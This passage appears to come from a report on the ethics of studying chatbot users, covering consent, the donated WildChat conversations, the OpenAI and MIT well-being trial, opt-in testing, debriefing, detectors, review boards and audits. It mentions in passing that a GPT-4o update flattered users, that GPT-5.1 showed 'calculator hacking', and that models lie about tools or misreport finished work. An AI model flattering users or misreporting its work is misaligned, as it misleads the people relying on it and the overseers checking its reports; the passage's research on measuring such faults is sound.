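A large company could recruit far more people. If 10 per cent of a billion weekly users opted in and each had one conversation a week, it would have 100 million conversations weekly, more than three times what it needs to catch a fault that occurs once in 10 million. METR's study, part of Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, still had about 250,000 conversations after leaving out people who hadn't allowed training. A start-up with 20,000 users has a much better case for saying it needs every conversation.

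The argument against asking is therefore strongest for severe faults that mainly affect people who would never volunteer. It is a good reason for companies to run an automated search for encouragement of delusions across all users, but it doesn't justify having contractors read chats to look for emojis and stock phrases, which turn up in any sample.

### Substitutes for asking everyone

Where asking every user is impractical, a company can use other methods to get some of the benefits of consent.

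| Method | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in early testing | People choose whether to risk a new version | The reactions of people who avoid new versions |
| Paid or volunteer panels | People know about the study and can leave | Natural use and most very rare faults |
| Donated public chats | Researchers use only chats that people gave them | The donors' privacy, and often recent kinds of use |
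| Telling users afterwards | People can reconsider bad advice | The chance to refuse beforehand |
| A visible label on test versions | People can be careful and report faults | Some natural behaviour |
| Detectors checked on other data | Employees don't need to read users' chats | Faults that nobody has defined |
| An outside review board | Someone without a growth target weighs the risks | Each person's own choice |
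| An outside audit | Someone checks that the company keeps its promises | Protection before the study begins |

### Donated conversations in WildChat

Users gave unusually explicit consent to being included in WildChat, the public collection that several of these studies have used. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. Visitors first had to accept an agreement explaining what data the researchers would collect, how the researchers might use and share it, and that the researchers could keep it for as long as necessary. A second pop-up then asked visitors to agree that their data "may be published or shared", and they could start chatting only after clicking "OK". Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet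 addresses.

The second pop-up made people face the most serious consequence separately, which a chatbot's terms of service rarely do. But the offer of free access may have pressured some of them to agree. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users may have had lower incomes or lived in countries that ban ChatGPT. Someone with no other way to use GPT-4 was less free to refuse than someone who could pay for it.

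Some donors also gave away more than they probably intended. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 of the conversations. Software had already removed personal details once, but a second detector still found some in more than 70 per cent of queries. That figure includes false alarms and names from fiction, but also details about real people who had not agreed to this, such as a student whose marks a teacher shared when asking for help with a recommendation letter. The dataset's creators removed more details after researchers warned them, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, but they can't delete copies that others have already downloaded. Replaying conversations privately at OpenAI involves weaker consent than WildChat but exposes people much less.

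WildChat is a fairly good substitute for private data in studies of ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations and used the results to forecast how often the models would misbehave in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. If a fault occurred 10 times per 100,000, an average error would put the WildChat forecast at about 24 or 4, and the forecast from ChatGPT conversations at about 18 or 6. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

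Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat prompts brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate real users encountered it, although people had written the prompts long before that model existed. For faults in agentic work, such as lying about tools or misreporting what the model has finished, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for other faults, probably because WildChat contains so little of that work.

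Even 10,000 of these conversations can be useful for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll gave that many prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so its agreement doesn't rule out that bias.

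These results suggest that volunteers' chats are informative even when the volunteers are unusual. They don't show how much accuracy is lost by using only chats from people who consent, because WildChat also differs from current ChatGPT traffic in its age, the website it was collected on and the length of its conversations. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two user messages. A panel of current ChatGPT users might well give more accurate results.

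Volunteers also don't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6 per cent of user messages in WildChat, about twice the share in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid writing on a site with accounts.

Researchers have few newer collections to use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a larger release of WildChat that runs to July 2025, but found such strange spikes in activity that it kept only conversations from before September 2024. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) considers LMSYS-Chat-1M short on background information and ShareGPT limited in size. People chose to share their ShareGPT conversations one at a time. That gives each person the most control, but few would choose to share an argument with a chatbot about their marriage, and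 Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the collection leaned heavily towards explanations, facts and code.

A company could avoid WildChat's privacy problem by asking its own users to donate their chats and not publishing them. Users could agree to let the company replay the chats and have a small, named team read them, and they would keep the right to remove a conversation later.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

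OpenAI has run a chatbot experiment on people who agreed to it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, wrote that a company should tell its users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and include only those who opt in. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore recruited people for a separate trial, with approval from WCG, an outside review board. They paid participants $100 for finishing the trial, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished.

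*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full design. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and told them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

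Chat logs alone could not have answered the same questions. In the trial, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. On the live ChatGPT service, voice users show more emotion than text users, perhaps because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Without the trial, that difference might suggest that a humanlike voice makes people dependent.

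The trial was much less natural than ordinary use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and many had to discuss assigned topics. Three in five recruits didn't finish, and those who did may have been unusually diligent. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

The trial was also too small to find rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 981 users would include fewer than one such person on average. The trial's 31,857 conversations were enough to find a fault that occurred in about one conversation in 10,000, but not a fault that appeared only in the chats of people in crisis.

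According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Its researchers had suggested reminding people in marathon sessions to take a break, but the company set the idea aside for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. Although it was fair to doubt the study's estimates because of its size, that was a poor reason to delay a reminder that would hardly have inconvenienced users.

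The results appeared in March 2025, about a month before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update based on an A/B test whose participants hadn't opted in. The update changed how ChatGPT responded to people's doubts and anger, so the principle that Phang and colleagues had just set out seems to apply to that test, even though OpenAI could say that it compared two versions of a product and was not an experiment on well-being.

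### Early testers, labels and explanations afterwards

After withdrawing that update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase to its testing, for users who wanted to give direct feedback before a launch. These volunteers accept the risk knowingly and are more likely to report a strange answer. They are also likely to be enthusiasts, who may enjoy a new personality that would harm someone else. The company would therefore still have to measure flattery directly, as well as asking volunteers whether they liked the model.

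Selection bias distorts a comparison between two versions of a model less than it distorts an estimate of how often a fault occurs. Suppose the company randomly gives half its volunteers the old version and half the new one. If a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 conversations with the old version and 20 times with the new, the new version has doubled the fault's rate among volunteers, even though neither figure matches the rate among the public. The comparison would mislead the company only if the new version affected volunteers differently from everyone else, for example by flattering only people who sound desperate.

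A company can also label a test version without spoiling the comparison. If only the new version carried a warning, its users might be more careful, and the company couldn't separate the model's effect from the label's. It could instead tell both groups, "You may be using a test version." Herath and colleagues make the same point about cameras, which distort a comparison less when both groups are filmed. The man with the deposit could then check the tenancy law himself before he wrote to his landlord. His caution might keep the company from seeing some of the harm a bad answer would otherwise have done, but preventing that harm is worth a slightly less natural result.

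Debriefing, or telling people about a study once it is over, works even when a warning would ruin the test. A useful message might tell users that they had a version that agreed too readily between 3 and 10 May, and that they should recheck any important advice from that week. It would also let them delete their data from the study. The company has to send the message quickly, so that a user can reconsider a letter before sending it or a court case before losing it. Debriefing can't restore the chance to refuse, so a company shouldn't use it to excuse a test that it had reason to think would harm people.

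Companies needn't send such messages about every layout change. For replays, which never affect anyone's answers, a yearly notice with a link to the setting would probably be enough.

### Detectors that need no reading of users' chats

A company also has to check whether its AI judges are right, and usually does so by having people read some of the chats. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested a way to do most of this checking on other conversations. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, they built detectors for eight kinds of reply that might harm people psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions or promising always to agree with the user. They trained the detectors on 47,062 model replies from artificial conversations, then tested them on WildChat and other collections from earlier research.

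Their best system uses a lightweight program to pick out suspicious replies and a language model to judge only those. On test replies that a person had labelled, about 86 per cent of its alarms were correct, and it caught about 76 per cent of the cases. On WildChat, it needed 97 per cent fewer judgements from the language model than having it judge every reply.

The detectors look only at the chatbot's replies, which reduces the need to process what users write. This protects users only partly, because a reply to the man about his deposit may well repeat that he is divorced. The accuracy figures may not hold for real conversations. In conversations from the companion app Replika, the language model often flagged role-play as a claim to have a body, and the researchers couldn't say how often it was wrong.

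The larger weakness is that somebody has to define a fault before building a detector for it. Detectors therefore suit known dangers that a company wants to watch for constantly, but they would not have discovered calculator hacking, because nobody had thought of it. A company could run detectors on everyone's chats and read only the chats of people who had agreed, both to check the detectors and to look for new faults.

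### Review boards and audits

In 2013, a year before the dispute over Facebook's emotion study, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed that companies set up consumer subject review boards. On each board, a small group of employees with varied training would review planned studies of customers under rules fixed in advance. But the members would be judging their own employer's product, which is a good reason to include outsiders.

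A few AI developers have ethics boards, mainly for formal research. Academics from outside the company chair and staff Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which reviews studies with human participants. Microsoft Research has an institutional review board for research involving people. In 2016, Facebook employees described their company's review group as a standing committee of five staff, including experts in law and ethics. OpenAI set up an expert council on well-being in October 2025, which gives advice but does not approve studies. None of these bodies is known to review ordinary A/B tests of chatbots, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have a standing board that must approve research on its users.

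The month-long trial therefore had an independent review that the A/B test of the GPT-4o update apparently lacked, even though that test led to a release that reached hundreds of millions of people. Companies tend to send a project for review if it looks like academic research, but that resemblance has little to do with how much harm the project could cause.

A review board couldn't examine every test of a new button or a shorter answer. It could concentrate on tests where staff suspect a harmful fault, studies of people in distress, and plans to read chats from people who have refused. It would need the power to stop a study. The Zurich team's committee could only give advice, which the team was free to ignore. A board can't consent on users' behalf, so its approval is a better substitute when asking them is impractical than when the company would prefer not to ask.

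Audits can check whether a company kept its promises. Imperial College London tested whether outsiders could identify anyone in Anthropic's published data. An auditor could also check whether a company respects refusals by picking, say, 300 users at random from those who had turned off model improvement and searching for their conversations in the data for a replay. If none of the 300 appeared, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the data included fewer than 1 per cent of the people who had refused. The auditor would have to search before software removed the account identifiers, because afterwards nobody could tell whose conversations were there.
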